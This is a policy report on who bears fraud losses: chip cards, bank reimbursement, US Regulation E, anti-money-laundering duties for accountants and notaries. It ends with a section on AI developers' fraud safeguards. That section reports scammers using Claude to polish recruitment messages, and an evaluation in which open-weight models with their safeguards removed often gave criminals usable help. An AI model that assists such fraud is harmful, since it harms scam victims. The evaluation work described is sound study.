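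Data from a longer period make the American case look less like displacement. Hayashi (2025) found in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that online debit fraud on dual-message networks rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the shift took effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years. The sharpest rise on single-message networks also came before the shift.

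Hayashi offers two explanations for the lack of displacement. American firms already had fairly advanced tools against online fraud, which other countries lacked when they adopted the chip a decade earlier. Criminals also had little reason to move, because in-person fraud was still easy. If the second explanation is right, criminals stayed because the rule had not stopped in-person fraud.

Online merchants in the US generally bear the loss from fraud, but the loss passes to the card issuer if the merchant uses 3D Secure, which makes the customer confirm the payment, for example with a one-time password or a fingerprint. On dual-message networks, merchants' losses from online fraud rose from 10.0 basis points in 2011 to 13.4 in 2021, while issuers' losses stayed at around 4. Even so, American merchants use 3D Secure much less than merchants in Australia, Britain and the EU. They may have calculated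 that an extra step at the checkout would lose them more in abandoned purchases than fraud does. In that case the liability rule is working as economists intend, and the fraud continues because preventing it would cost more than the fraud does.

Since the mid-2010s, Australia and France have reduced their online fraud rates from more than 20 basis points, with stronger customer checks and live monitoring of payments. EU law requires such checks on many online payments, so a direct legal requirement to take a precaution was part of the change in France.

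Merchants' share of losses from all types of debit card fraud rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*, which cites Federal Reserve figures for large issuers.

### Comparing crimes by who pays

The chip card and cash machine cases involve payments that someone other than the customer made. For scams like the one on Joan, the most direct American comparison is *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, by Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa, which sorts the FBI's complaint categories by who usually bears the loss. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries usually do not.

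Moore's explanation is that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to scams where intermediaries don't have to pay. He argues that banks are the least-cost avoider for business email compromise, in which a criminal tricks a company into paying a false invoice. Banks have seen thousands of these attacks and can compare each payment with the customer's usual ones, while most companies have never seen one until they are targeted.

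| FBI complaints in 2023 | Who usually pays, according to Moore | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | Intermediary | 298,878 | $18.7m | $63 |
| Credit card and cheque fraud | Intermediary | 13,718 | $173.6m | $12,700 |
| Identity theft | Intermediary | 19,778 | $126.2m | $6,400 |
| Goods not paid for or not delivered | Intermediary | 50,523 | $309.6m | $6,100 |
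| Business email compromise | Victim | 21,489 | $2,946.8m | $137,000 |
| Investment fraud | Victim | 39,570 | $4,570.3m | $115,000 |

The $11.5 billion total is too high for the crimes Moore names. The eleven categories he lists on the victims' side add up to $9.7 billion, so the total seems to include others he left out. The gap is still about fifteenfold.

A more serious problem is that people whose bank has refunded them have little reason to complain to the FBI. The Federal Reserve counted $7.5 billion of card fraud in 2016, more than forty times the card and cheque fraud reported to the FBI in 2023. Using the Federal Reserve's figure instead of the FBI's would raise the intermediaries' side from $628 million to about $8 billion, close to the $9.7 billion on the other side. The calculation is rough, because the years differ and scam victims under-report too, but it shows that the fifteenfold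 gap partly reflects who files complaints.

Phishing also makes the gap look larger. It accounts for more than three-quarters of the complaints on the intermediaries' side and almost none of the money. A phishing email is often only the start of a crime. Suppose an accounts clerk gives away a password, and the criminal uses it to read the company's email and send a false invoice for $200,000. The company will probably report business email compromise, so the loss appears on the victims' side although the crime began with phishing. Reported phishing losses also fell from $160 million to $18.7 million between 2022 and 2023. No change in liability explains that drop, but a change in how people or the FBI classified complaints might.

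Moore's sorting is debatable because half the money on the intermediaries' side comes from goods not paid for or not delivered. In these cases, a buyer who used a credit card can often get a refund, but one who sent a bank transfer usually cannot. Moving that category to the other side would widen the gap, so Moore did not sort it this way to suit his case.

The hardest objection is that low losses and bank liability could both follow from a fraud being easy to spot. The law makes banks pay mostly when a stranger has used the customer's account. These are also the frauds that banks can detect most easily, because the stranger uses a new phone or buys things the customer never buys. The signs are weaker when the real customer makes the payment.

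Changes over time don't settle this. Between 2021 and 2023, losses on the intermediaries' side fell by 31% while those on the victims' side rose by more than half, as Moore's account of criminals changing targets would predict. But the rules on who pays didn't change in those years, and most of the increase came from investment fraud, which tripled. The growth of cryptocurrency, which lets victims send money abroad without a bank transfer to the criminal, could have caused the same shift.

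Moore's own experience is better evidence of how liability affects a firm's conduct. In April 2024 he paid $789.99 to a scammer who had sent a payment request through PayPal. He reported it the next evening, and PayPal closed the case within 18 minutes because he had made the payment himself. Nobody at PayPal told him to ring his bank at once, although the money did not leave his account until more than a day later. One case cannot show how PayPal treats other customers, but it illustrates an easy precaution that a firm may neglect when the loss is not its own.

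### What American law covers in 2026

The line between Moore's two groups comes largely from Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It limits what a consumer can lose from an unauthorised electronic payment. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days loses at most $50, and one who reports it later loses at most $500. A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it may bear any further losses. The rule does not protect companies, or consumers who made the payment themselves.

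Complaints suggest the distinction matters more than it used to. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received roughly fourteen times as many complaints a month about domestic money transfers in 2025 as in the previous two years. Banks that refused claims often said the customer had supplied a PIN or code, or had taken part in the transaction. A jump that large probably has causes besides fraud, such as more people learning how to complain.

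Victims outside Regulation E can sue their bank under state law, with uneven results. Toutant (2026), in *PNC Bank Loses Bid for Release From Suit Over Fraud*, describes the case of Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old from New Jersey. In June 2024 Maas received a false bill for antivirus software and called the number on it. The criminals offered him a refund and gained access to his computer. One of them then claimed to have paid $300,000 into his account by accident, and they showed him a forged PNC Bank statement listing the deposit. They told him to correct the error by buying gold coins and handing them over. He withdrew $390,000, nearly all his savings, in two visits to his branch. According to the lawsuit, he was on the phone with one of the criminals throughout the first visit, and the employee who served him asked no questions and remarked that gold was a good investment.

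PNC argued that it owed Maas no duty of care and that the commercial code governing bank payments ruled out his negligence claim. Maas's lawyer argued that the bank took on a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, when its employee advised Maas about gold. On 18 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Each side must now disclose its evidence, according to his lawyers' announcement, Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiff Defeats Bank’s Motion to Dismiss in Elder Financial Exploitation Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether PNC must pay.

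A federal court in New York reached the opposite result in a similar case, dismissing a 79-year-old man's claim, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Criminals had persuaded him that hackers were after his savings, and he had sent $1,511,700 to accounts in Hong Kong in seven transfers over 23 days.

If the remark about gold is what separates the two cases, a cautious bank has reason to tell its staff to say less. That would be a poor result, because staff who ask awkward questions are among the few people who can interrupt a scam. A statute could avoid this by stating what banks must do, or by making them pay regardless of what their staff said.

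Congress has considered such a statute. The Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, introduced in August 2024, would have extended the federal protection to people tricked into sending money and divided the cost between the sending and receiving banks, much as Britain does. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The TRAPS Act, introduced later in 2025, would set up a task force on payment scams but would not change the rules on who pays.

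### The banks behind spam-advertised goods

The closest precedent for pressuring the receiving bank comes from the trade in counterfeit medicines, fake watches and pirated software, which sellers once advertised in billions of spam emails. The sellers relied on a chain of suppliers for web addresses, hosting, card payments and delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues (2011) looked for the weakest link in that chain. They collected three months of spam, visited the advertised websites and placed more than 100 orders, recording which bank received each payment.

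Thousands of websites depended on very few banks, and just three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a lost merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks because the seller had to persuade another bank to open one.

In *Priceless*, Damon McCoy and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners acted on this. The owners bought goods from the sites, identified the bank and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which can fine a bank for serving such merchants. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues placed their own orders with sellers of medicines and software. Banks closed the accounts the owners had complained about, and sellers struggled to replace them. Some sellers dropped the products of a software company that complained persistently.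 Others began screening customers to avoid test purchases and lost genuine sales as a result.

The contrast with filtering is large. In 2010, a network of infected computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam. Anderson cites an estimate that it earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. Anderson drew a different lesson, that governments should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible.

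McCoy and colleagues relied on complaints that others were already making, so they had no comparable group of sellers who drew no complaints. They measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much crime there was. The sellers were also unusually exposed because they needed strangers to pay by card, whereas someone who persuades victims to make bank transfers needs only a mule account.

The banks in these studies faced fines from the card networks and the possible loss of the right to process cards, but were not repaying victims. The pressure worked quickly because the complaint named a particular account and the bank could close it the same day.

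### When moving the loss reduces fraud

The results differed mainly because some of the firms that had to pay for fraud had more control over preventing it than others. An American bank that lost a dispute over a withdrawal ran the cash machine, issued the card and employed the staff who might have stolen the PIN. A shop that lost money to a counterfeit card controlled only its terminal. The banks behind the spam websites could close an account as soon as they learned of it.

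A firm that is liable for fraud and able to prevent it still has little reason to do so if covering the losses costs less, as it may for merchants who avoid 3D Secure. A liability rule also achieves little if a firm can satisfy it by installing one device while criminals use another route. A merchant with a chip terminal had done everything the 2015 rule could make it do, but a thief could still pay in its store with a stolen card. Regulators would probably have done better to make the parties that set the rules on PINs and magnetic stripes bear the losses those rules caused.

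When these conditions aren't met, moving the liability mainly changes who pays. That can still be worth doing, because a bank can spread a loss of $390,000 across millions of customers and Maas could not. But a government that wants this result is using liability as insurance for victims, and should compare it with other ways of compensating them.

On this reading, Britain's reimbursement requirement falls between the cash machines and the chip cards. Joan's bank has less control than the student's bank, which can shut the account the criminals depend on. The student's bank is in much the same position as the banks in the spam studies, except that a criminal who loses one mule account can rent another for a few hundred pounds. Pressure on receiving banks should therefore reduce fraud much more if it makes accounts hard to get everywhere than if one careless bank will still open them.

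## Do anti-money-laundering duties on accountants, notaries and lawyers stop crime?

A shell company is harder for Joan's callers to arrange than a mule account, because in most countries an accountant, notary or lawyer who sets one up must first carry out customer due diligence. Governments have imposed this duty for more than two decades to stop money laundering (hiding the source of criminal money), so any effect on crime should be visible by now.

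### What the duties require

Suppose a man called Daniel Reeve asks an accountant in Leeds to form the company that will later receive Joan's money. He says it will offer business consultancy. British law requires the accountant to go through roughly these steps:

1. Identify Reeve and check his identity against a passport or an electronic database.
2. Find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. Britain and the EU both draw the line at about a quarter of the shares. If Reeve will hold 30% and a Cypriot company 70%, the accountant has to find out who owns the Cypriot company, and keep going until the chain ends in a person.
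3. Ask what the company is for and, if the risk is high, where its money will come from. Senior politicians and clients from high-risk countries get closer scrutiny.
4. Refuse the work if Reeve does not supply what the checks need, and consider reporting him.
5. Send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency on any suspicion of criminal money, without telling Reeve. The accountant can ask the agency for consent to continue, and may go ahead if it raises no objection within seven working days.
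6. Keep the records for five years and watch for anything odd while Reeve remains a client.

A notary who handles the purchase of a flat follows much the same steps and looks harder at where the price comes from.

Reeve may pass all the accountant's checks. If the criminals pay him £500 to pose as the company's owner, he can show his own passport, and his consultancy is unlikely to stand out because thousands of honest people set them up. The accountant can then obey the law and still form the company. The police get a record of Reeve's real name, which they can use after Joan reports the fraud. The duty deters this crime only if enough people turn down the £500 because they know about the record.

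In much of continental Europe, selling property or setting up a limited company requires a notary, so criminals can choose which notary to use but can't avoid using one. In Britain, Reeve could register the company online himself without an accountant, although new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House since November 2025.

### How the rules came to cover the professions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets the international standard. Its first recommendations, in 1990, dealt mainly with banks. As banks grew stricter, officials worried that launderers were turning to professionals who could put a company or a property deal between the criminal and the bank. In 1999 G8 ministers met in Moscow and discussed the responsibilities of these "gatekeepers". An EU directive extended anti-money-laundering duties to notaries,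 lawyers and accountants in 2001, and the FATF did the same internationally when it revised its recommendations in 2003.

For lawyers, notaries and accountants, the standard applies only to certain jobs, such as buying and selling property, managing a client's money, and creating or running companies. It does not cover defending someone in court. The FATF cannot make law, but it inspects countries and publishes lists of those that fall short, which makes foreign banks warier of customers from those countries. This pressure has led legislatures to act, and almost every country now has a system for detecting and reporting criminal money. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges how widespread these systems are, then asks whether they have any effect.

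### Where the law stands in December 2026

| Place | Duties on accountants, notaries and lawyers | Who supervises them | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, under national laws that follow EU directives | National authorities and professional bodies | A single EU rulebook applies from July 2027 |
| UK | Yes | 22 professional bodies and the tax authority | The Financial Conduct Authority takes over between 2028 and 2030, if Parliament passes the bill |
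| Australia | Yes, since 1 July 2026 | AUSTRAC, the financial crime agency | AUSTRAC is pursuing firms that have not enrolled |
| US | No general duty | – | An appeal over a property reporting rule |

The EU's new rulebook will replace the differing national versions of these duties. A new EU authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms, while national supervisors will continue to oversee notaries, lawyers and accountants.

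In Britain the debate is about who should supervise the professionals who carry out these checks. RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026), from a London security think tank, reports that about 60,000 firms will move to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already supervises banks. Under the present system, members can leave a professional body they find too strict. In October 2025 the government chose a single supervisor over the milder options it had considered in *Reform of the anti-money laundering and counter-terrorism financing supervision regime*, including stronger powers for the office that oversees the professional bodies. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which makes the change, had reached committee stage in the Commons by late November 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026).

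Rose (2026), in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*, reports objections raised in the House of Lords. Baroness Kramer expected fees to rise sharply, and Lord Vaux complained that the government had not worked out what it would cost a small firm to answer to two regulators. The minister replied that 23 regulators were doing one job and that the cost would not be materially greater. The Law Society of Scotland told MPs that the plans would weaken the fight against economic crime and could raise costs for homebuyers (Scottish Legal News, *Law Society*).

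Australia extended its anti-money-laundering duties to several professions on a single day. AUSTRAC's *AML/CTF obligations factsheet for tranche 2 reporting entities* (2025) lists lawyers, conveyancers, accountants, estate agents, company service providers and dealers in precious metals and stones. AUSTRAC expected the number of businesses it regulates to grow from about 19,000 to nearly 100,000. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's *AML/CTF reforms* estimates that more than 50,000 businesses had not enrolled, which would be over half of the newcomers. It suggests that some owners did not know about the law, some decided to ignore it, and others restructured or closed rather than comply. AUSTRAC began sending formal notices demanding information, and on 1 October Tse (2026), in *AML/CTF*, reported the first fines.

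The United States has moved the other way. American lawyers and accountants have never had a general duty to check their clients for money laundering. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 instead required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN permanently exempted American companies in August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Supreme Court then declined to hear two challenges to what remains of the Act, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

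FinCEN also made a rule that, from 1 March 2026, required one of the professionals involved in a home sale to report the buyer's owners whenever a company or trust bought the home without a bank mortgage. The rule ranked seven roles, from the closing agent to the person who drafts the deed, and put the duty on whoever held the highest-ranked role in the sale (Granwell and Titens, 2026, *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?*). Two federal courts upheld the rule, but on 19 March a third, in Texas, struck it down, ruling that Congress had not authorised FinCEN to demand such reports. The government has appealed, and nobody has to file in the meantime.

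### Researchers posing as clients

The best test of whether professionals follow the rules comes from Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. In 2010 and 2011 their team emailed almost 3,800 firms that form companies, in more than 170 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential. They asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. The team varied the customer's nationality and other details at random, so that some customers looked riskier than others. A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of photo identification, and partly if it asked for an ordinary copy. It failed if it offered to form the company without photo identification.

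The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with slightly over 5,400 approaches. Findley and colleagues set the two rounds side by side:

| Response to the request | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Would form the company with certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Would form it with an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Would form it with no photo identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

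In the first round, 22% of the firms' replies broke the rule outright. A customer had to approach about eleven firms on average to find one that would form an anonymous company. Ten years later, the average was ten. Much of the world had tightened its laws on company ownership in the meantime, mostly in 2012 and 2013, but on this measure firms' compliance had not improved.

Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because they searched harder for firms the second time and some of the old ones had closed. The rise in refusals may also be an improvement that is not reflected in the count of anonymous offers. Public registers of company owners, a major reform of the decade, did not require proof (Britain's once listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven), so their effect could not show up in the results.

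The differences between countries give the duties more support than the trend does. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get an anonymous company, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in OECD countries complied less often. Offshore centres had come under heavy pressure to regulate company formation, whereas American states required almost nothing. Of the 336 American replies that offered to form a company, 274 included no request for photo identification. These replies show what happens without a duty, so they aren't evidence against having one. Across all the jurisdictions with enough replies, compliance had a real but loose link to the strictness of the law on paper, which accounted for about 17% of the variation.

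Firms paid little attention to risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (AJPS, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to offer an anonymous company when the request hinted at terrorism or mentioned the American tax authorities, but they were also less likely to ask for the right documents. So worried firms tended to avoid such customers instead of checking them.

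The experiment shows how little work a criminal needs to do to find a willing firm, although it recorded offers made by email, not completed companies, and some firms might have asked for a passport later. It did not measure crime. If each email takes ten minutes, ten approaches take under two hours and 25 take about four, which is little time to spend on getting a company that can receive £20,000. As with mule accounts, raising the average standard does little while a few careless firms remain. If only one firm in a thousand would agree, though, the search would take about four weeks of full-time work, and each approach would carry some risk that the firm reports the criminal.

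#### Spain's answer to criminals who try another office

Spain has gone further than most countries in dealing with clients who move from one notary to the next. In 2005 its notaries set up a central prevention body, the Órgano Centralizado de Prevención. Notaries send standard information about their deeds to a shared index, which the body's analysts search for patterns that no single notary could see, such as one man founding eight companies through eight different notaries. The analysts report suspicious cases to the authorities on the profession's behalf. The FATF praised the arrangement when it evaluated Spain in 2014.

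This design is appealing for fighting fraud because a central body might see that Reeve owns five consultancies, all formed in the same month, while Reeve's accountant sees only one. But there seems to be no study that compares crime before and after Spain introduced the system, or in similar countries with and without it. There seem to be no such studies of notaries' duties generally, either. Praise for the system is based on how well it is built and how useful the police find it.

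### Naming the owners behind property

Property is a good place to look for an effect on criminals' behaviour, because every sale leaves a record. The Tax Justice Network's *Beneficial ownership of real estate around the world* (2026) lists fraud among the crimes that make use of property.

Starting in March 2016, FinCEN ordered title insurance companies, which insure buyers against problems with their legal ownership, to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Only the authorities saw the names. The first orders covered homes of $3 million or more in Manhattan and $1 million or more in Miami-Dade. By 2018 they covered 22 counties.

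Two teams studied the orders using the same property records and reached opposite conclusions. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala (summarized in their ProMarket article, 2018) looked for a sudden break when the first orders took effect. They estimated that cash purchases by companies fell by 66%, or about $45 billion a year, in a sample of 17 states and Washington, DC. Prices at the top of the market in the affected counties grew 4 to 5% less than expected. They interpreted the drop in purchases as a measure of how many buyers wanted to hide from the authorities.

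In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) used sales from 2014 to 2019 to compare counties that came under the orders at different times with counties that had not. They found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of cash purchases by companies. Sales did not bunch just below the price thresholds, as they do when buyers want to stay under a tax limit. Purchases by newly formed companies or companies from secretive states such as Delaware did not fall.

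Collin and colleagues have the better case. They trace the earlier result to a probable error in classifying buyers, and the drop largely disappears when they correct it. The drop that Hundtofte and Rantala found also appeared across the country, including in places the orders did not cover, which is another reason to doubt it. Hundtofte and Rantala attribute this to buyers' fear of further rules. That is possible, and a comparison between counties would miss such a nationwide effect. But a change in how the data recorded buyers would also show up everywhere at once.

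The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. Collin and colleagues cite a count of $2.3 billion laundered through American property between 2015 and 2020, which they regard as a serious underestimate. By Hundtofte and Rantala's figures, companies were spending roughly $68 billion a year in cash on homes in the sample. Even if launderers accounted for ten times the known amount, they would make up only about 7% of this spending, so their departure might go undetected. Collin and colleagues think it more likely that buyers had little reason to fear the reporting. Suspicious money kept flowing into the counties, some title companies may have complied only in part, and the information seemed to go unused, with no seizure or prosecution publicly linked to it.

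British evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain made foreign companies that own British property name their owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that purchases by companies registered in tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. A regulated professional must verify what a foreign company declares, and a company that does not register cannot become the legal owner of land it buys. The American orders had no such automatic penalty. However, sanctions on Russians in the same year may explain part of the fall if those buyers favoured tax havens.

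A fall in one market does not mean less crime. According to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program*, new registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, a favourite of launderers, fell by more than 70% when Britain made the partnerships report their owners. The report attributes the fall to criminals moving their money elsewhere when they take the threat of reporting seriously.

### How much criminal money the system catches

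In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), the best-known attack on the whole system, Ronald Pol estimated that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. Other estimates are also low. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of laundered proceeds worldwide, and Europol later estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

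Pol's measure counts only the money recovered, which is just one aim of the duties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals in a country earn £100 billion a year without the duties and £90 billion with them, because laundering has become expensive enough to deter some of them. If the police recover £90 million, Pol's measure gives 0.1% and leaves out the £10 billion fall in criminal earnings. The reports also help the police find suspects and prove other crimes. Estimates of total criminal earnings are largely guesswork, so the percentage recovered is too.

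That reply counters Pol's figure but does not show that the £10 billion exists. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday examined the FATF's country evaluations in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018). Evaluators mostly had counts of activity, such as reports filed and cases opened, and made little use even of those. A country can file twice as many reports because it has more crime, or because its accountants are more careful or more fearful. Levi and colleagues concluded that nobody could say how well the system works until governments collected better information. In 2019 David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said there was "a 100% failure rate" in banks' preventive measures, according to Findley and colleagues.

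Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams measured an effect on criminals' money directly, though they studied banks rather than professionals. After Colombia tightened its banks' anti-money-laundering duties in 2008, deposits fell in districts with a lot of drug trafficking, so the rules did push some money out of the banks. But banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from them invested less, sold less and employed fewer people.

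### When heavier fines produce worse reports

A natural response to weak compliance is a bigger fine. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how this can backfire. He modelled banks, but the logic fits an accountant equally well. The law punishes an accountant who fails to report a launderer and does not punish one who reports an honest client. Call the chance that a client is laundering money *p*, the chance that an unreported launderer later comes to light *q*, the fine *F*, and the cost of writing a report *c*. An accountant who cares only about money reports the client when

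*p · q · F > c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report costs an accountant £200 to write, that 5% of unreported launderers are later discovered, and that the fine for not reporting one is £20,000. The accountant reports any client who is more than 20% likely to be a launderer. If the fine rises to £400,000, the threshold drops to 1%. Now suppose ten of the accountant's clients look very suspicious and are each 50% likely to be launderers, while a hundred look slightly odd and are each 3% likely. The police have time to investigate ten reports and cannot tell from the paperwork which ones are strong.

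| | Fine of £20,000 | Fine of £400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients reported | 10 | 110 |
| Launderers among them, on average | 5 | 8 |
| Launderers the police find, on average | 5 | 0.7 |

The higher fine produces more reports but fewer arrests. In the extreme, the accountant reports every client, so the reports give the police no useful information and the accountant has no reason to examine clients. Takáts argued that American experience fitted the model, since fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. He suggested lowering fines or charging a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of £3,800 would restore the 20% threshold even with the higher fine.

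The result depends on the police being unable to sort the reports. If accountants explain their reasons and software can rank what they write, weak reports do less damage. Some fines are still useful, because few people report if nobody is punished. Lawyers and accountants may be closer to reporting too little than banks are. British banks send in the great majority of reports and the professions only a very small share, so some extra pressure from the FCA on the professions might improve the reports the police receive, while the same pressure on banks might not.

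### What honest clients pay

Firms can also protect themselves by refusing customers, which bankers call de-risking. A bank that earns £100 a year from a small charity working in Syria has little reason to spend £500 on checking it. In 2024 a committee of British MPs reported that large banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year. Most of these closures probably had other causes, such as dormant accounts, but it is hard to tell which were de-risking.

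The ban on warning clients makes mistakes hard to correct. If the accountant reports and drops Reeve, and he turns out to be an honest consultant with an untidy passport history, nobody can tell him about the report. He therefore cannot answer the suspicion, and the next firm may drop him too. People without standard documents, such as recent migrants, are the most likely to face this problem.

The paperwork falls mainly on lawful business. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year under its property rule, each with 111 fields, or about 90 million answers in total. Granwell and Titens say more than 642,000 staff would have needed training every year. Nobody knows how many of the reported purchases would have involved criminal money, or therefore what it would have cost to expose each one.

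### Legal confidentiality

Lawyers can object to these duties, as accountants and banks mostly cannot, on the ground that clients who fear being reported may conceal the facts and then get bad advice or a bad defence. Most systems therefore exempt what a lawyer learns while defending a client or advising on the client's legal position. The exemption does not protect a client who uses the lawyer to commit a crime, so Reeve could not claim it for a letter asking a solicitor to help him launder Joan's savings.

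Courts have disagreed about how far these duties can apply to lawyers. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the duty to report, because it covered transactions such as property deals and stopped once a lawyer was acting in or advising on court proceedings. In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that parts of the federal scheme were unconstitutional when applied to lawyers, because they let officials search law offices without adequately protecting clients' secrets and made lawyers collect information that the state could use against clients. Canadian lawyers now follow identification rules set by their own professional bodies.

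Any exemption for lawyers gives criminals a reason to choose a lawyer over an accountant for the same job. Lawyers also hold many clients' money in one pooled account, so a bank may see a payment from a law firm without knowing whose money it is. The most workable compromise is to give lawyers the same duties as accountants when they do the same work, such as forming a company or moving money, but not when they explain the law to a suspect. The distinction is difficult to apply when a client wants both in the same meeting.

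### What carries over to fraud

Anti-money-laundering duties are designed to detect criminal money, and there is none when Reeve asks the accountant to set up his company, because the criminals have not yet rung Joan. The accountant must identify Reeve and can refuse him, but has nothing to report unless his story is itself suspicious. The identity checks therefore carry over to fraud better than the reports do. Reports become useful later, if the accountant stays on to do the books and sees £20,000 arrive from a pensioner for "consultancy".

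The checks also matter more for frauds that rely on a convincing business. Criminals who steal £20,000 by phone can manage with mule accounts, but a fake investment firm, or a gang that sends companies false invoices for $200,000, needs a business name and a bank account that look right to the victim. Investment scams are Britain's costliest type of APP fraud, so a professional who turns away fake investment companies could prevent larger losses. Forming a company takes days, so the professional does not face the deadline that Joan's bank did.

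Unlike most money laundering, fraud also has a victim who complains. A regulator could count the reported frauds that ran through each formation agent's companies and inspect the agents with the most. Like the complaints about spammers' banks, this would single out particular offenders, without requiring honest firms to file more reports.

Researchers could use the same records to test whether the duties reduce fraud. Australia offers an early chance to do this because its professions came under the rules on 1 July 2026, nine months before the main scam duties on its banks, phone companies and platforms start on 31 March 2027. During those nine months, researchers can compare changes in frauds that use newly formed companies with changes in frauds that use personal accounts. The missing enrolments will weaken any effect, but they also let researchers compare towns where most professionals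 enrolled with towns where few did.

Britain could produce better evidence. The FCA will take over supervision of some 60,000 firms in stages between 2028 and 2030, and it could choose the order at random within each type of firm. Researchers could then pose as clients, as Findley's team did, and approach the same firms before and after the transfer. If the transferred firms asked for more passports but reported frauds ran through new companies as often as before, the duties would be changing paperwork without reducing crime. If those frauds also fell, and frauds through personal accounts did not rise to replace them, there would at last be good evidence that a professional's refusal prevents crime.

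## Can AI developers recognise and stop fraud?

The accountant meets Daniel Reeve before Joan's phone rings. The company whose AI the criminals use may also have contact with them weeks before any money moves. People who want duties on AI developers expect developers to use this early contact to prevent fraud. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how AI models respond to fraudsters, and two large developers published accounts of scam gangs they had banned.

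### What each safeguard looks for

Developers have five main safeguards against fraud, and each depends on different information.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The wording of the request and the conversation so far | Honest and criminal requests can be identical |
| Monitoring of accounts | Patterns across many conversations | A gang may spread its work over several companies' models |
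| Bans | Links between accounts that belong to the same people | The gang can go to another company |
| Consent check for voices | A new recording from the speaker, to compare with the uploaded voice | Only companies that run the check are covered |
| Marking of output | A hidden pattern that other software can read | Somebody has to look for the pattern in time |

A model refuses a request mostly because its developer trained it to. Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that score requests and answers for signs of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has added software that summarises large numbers of conversations so that its investigators can look for patterns.

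Refusing to write scam messages is difficult because they often contain nothing unusual. "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, text me on this number" is usually true. "Only three places left at this price, so reply tonight" could come from a yoga studio or a fake investment firm. The text doesn't reveal whether the phone is lost or the firm exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing. Some criminals ask only for help with their English. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam whose operators posed as hiring managers at real organisations. They gave Claude clumsy English and asked it to rewrite it as a native speaker would, a request that many honest job applicants also make.

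### Asking a chatbot how to commit fraud

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, measured how much practical help a criminal could get from a chatbot. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They wrote scenarios with police and policy experts for three crimes: a romance scam, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. They asked fourteen models twelve questions in a row, following each crime from planning to the search for more victims, and collected 20,088 answers.

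Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 by how ready they were to use. A refusal scored 1, general remarks scored 2, and material that a criminal could use immediately scored 4. About 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. Two of the fourteen models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more.

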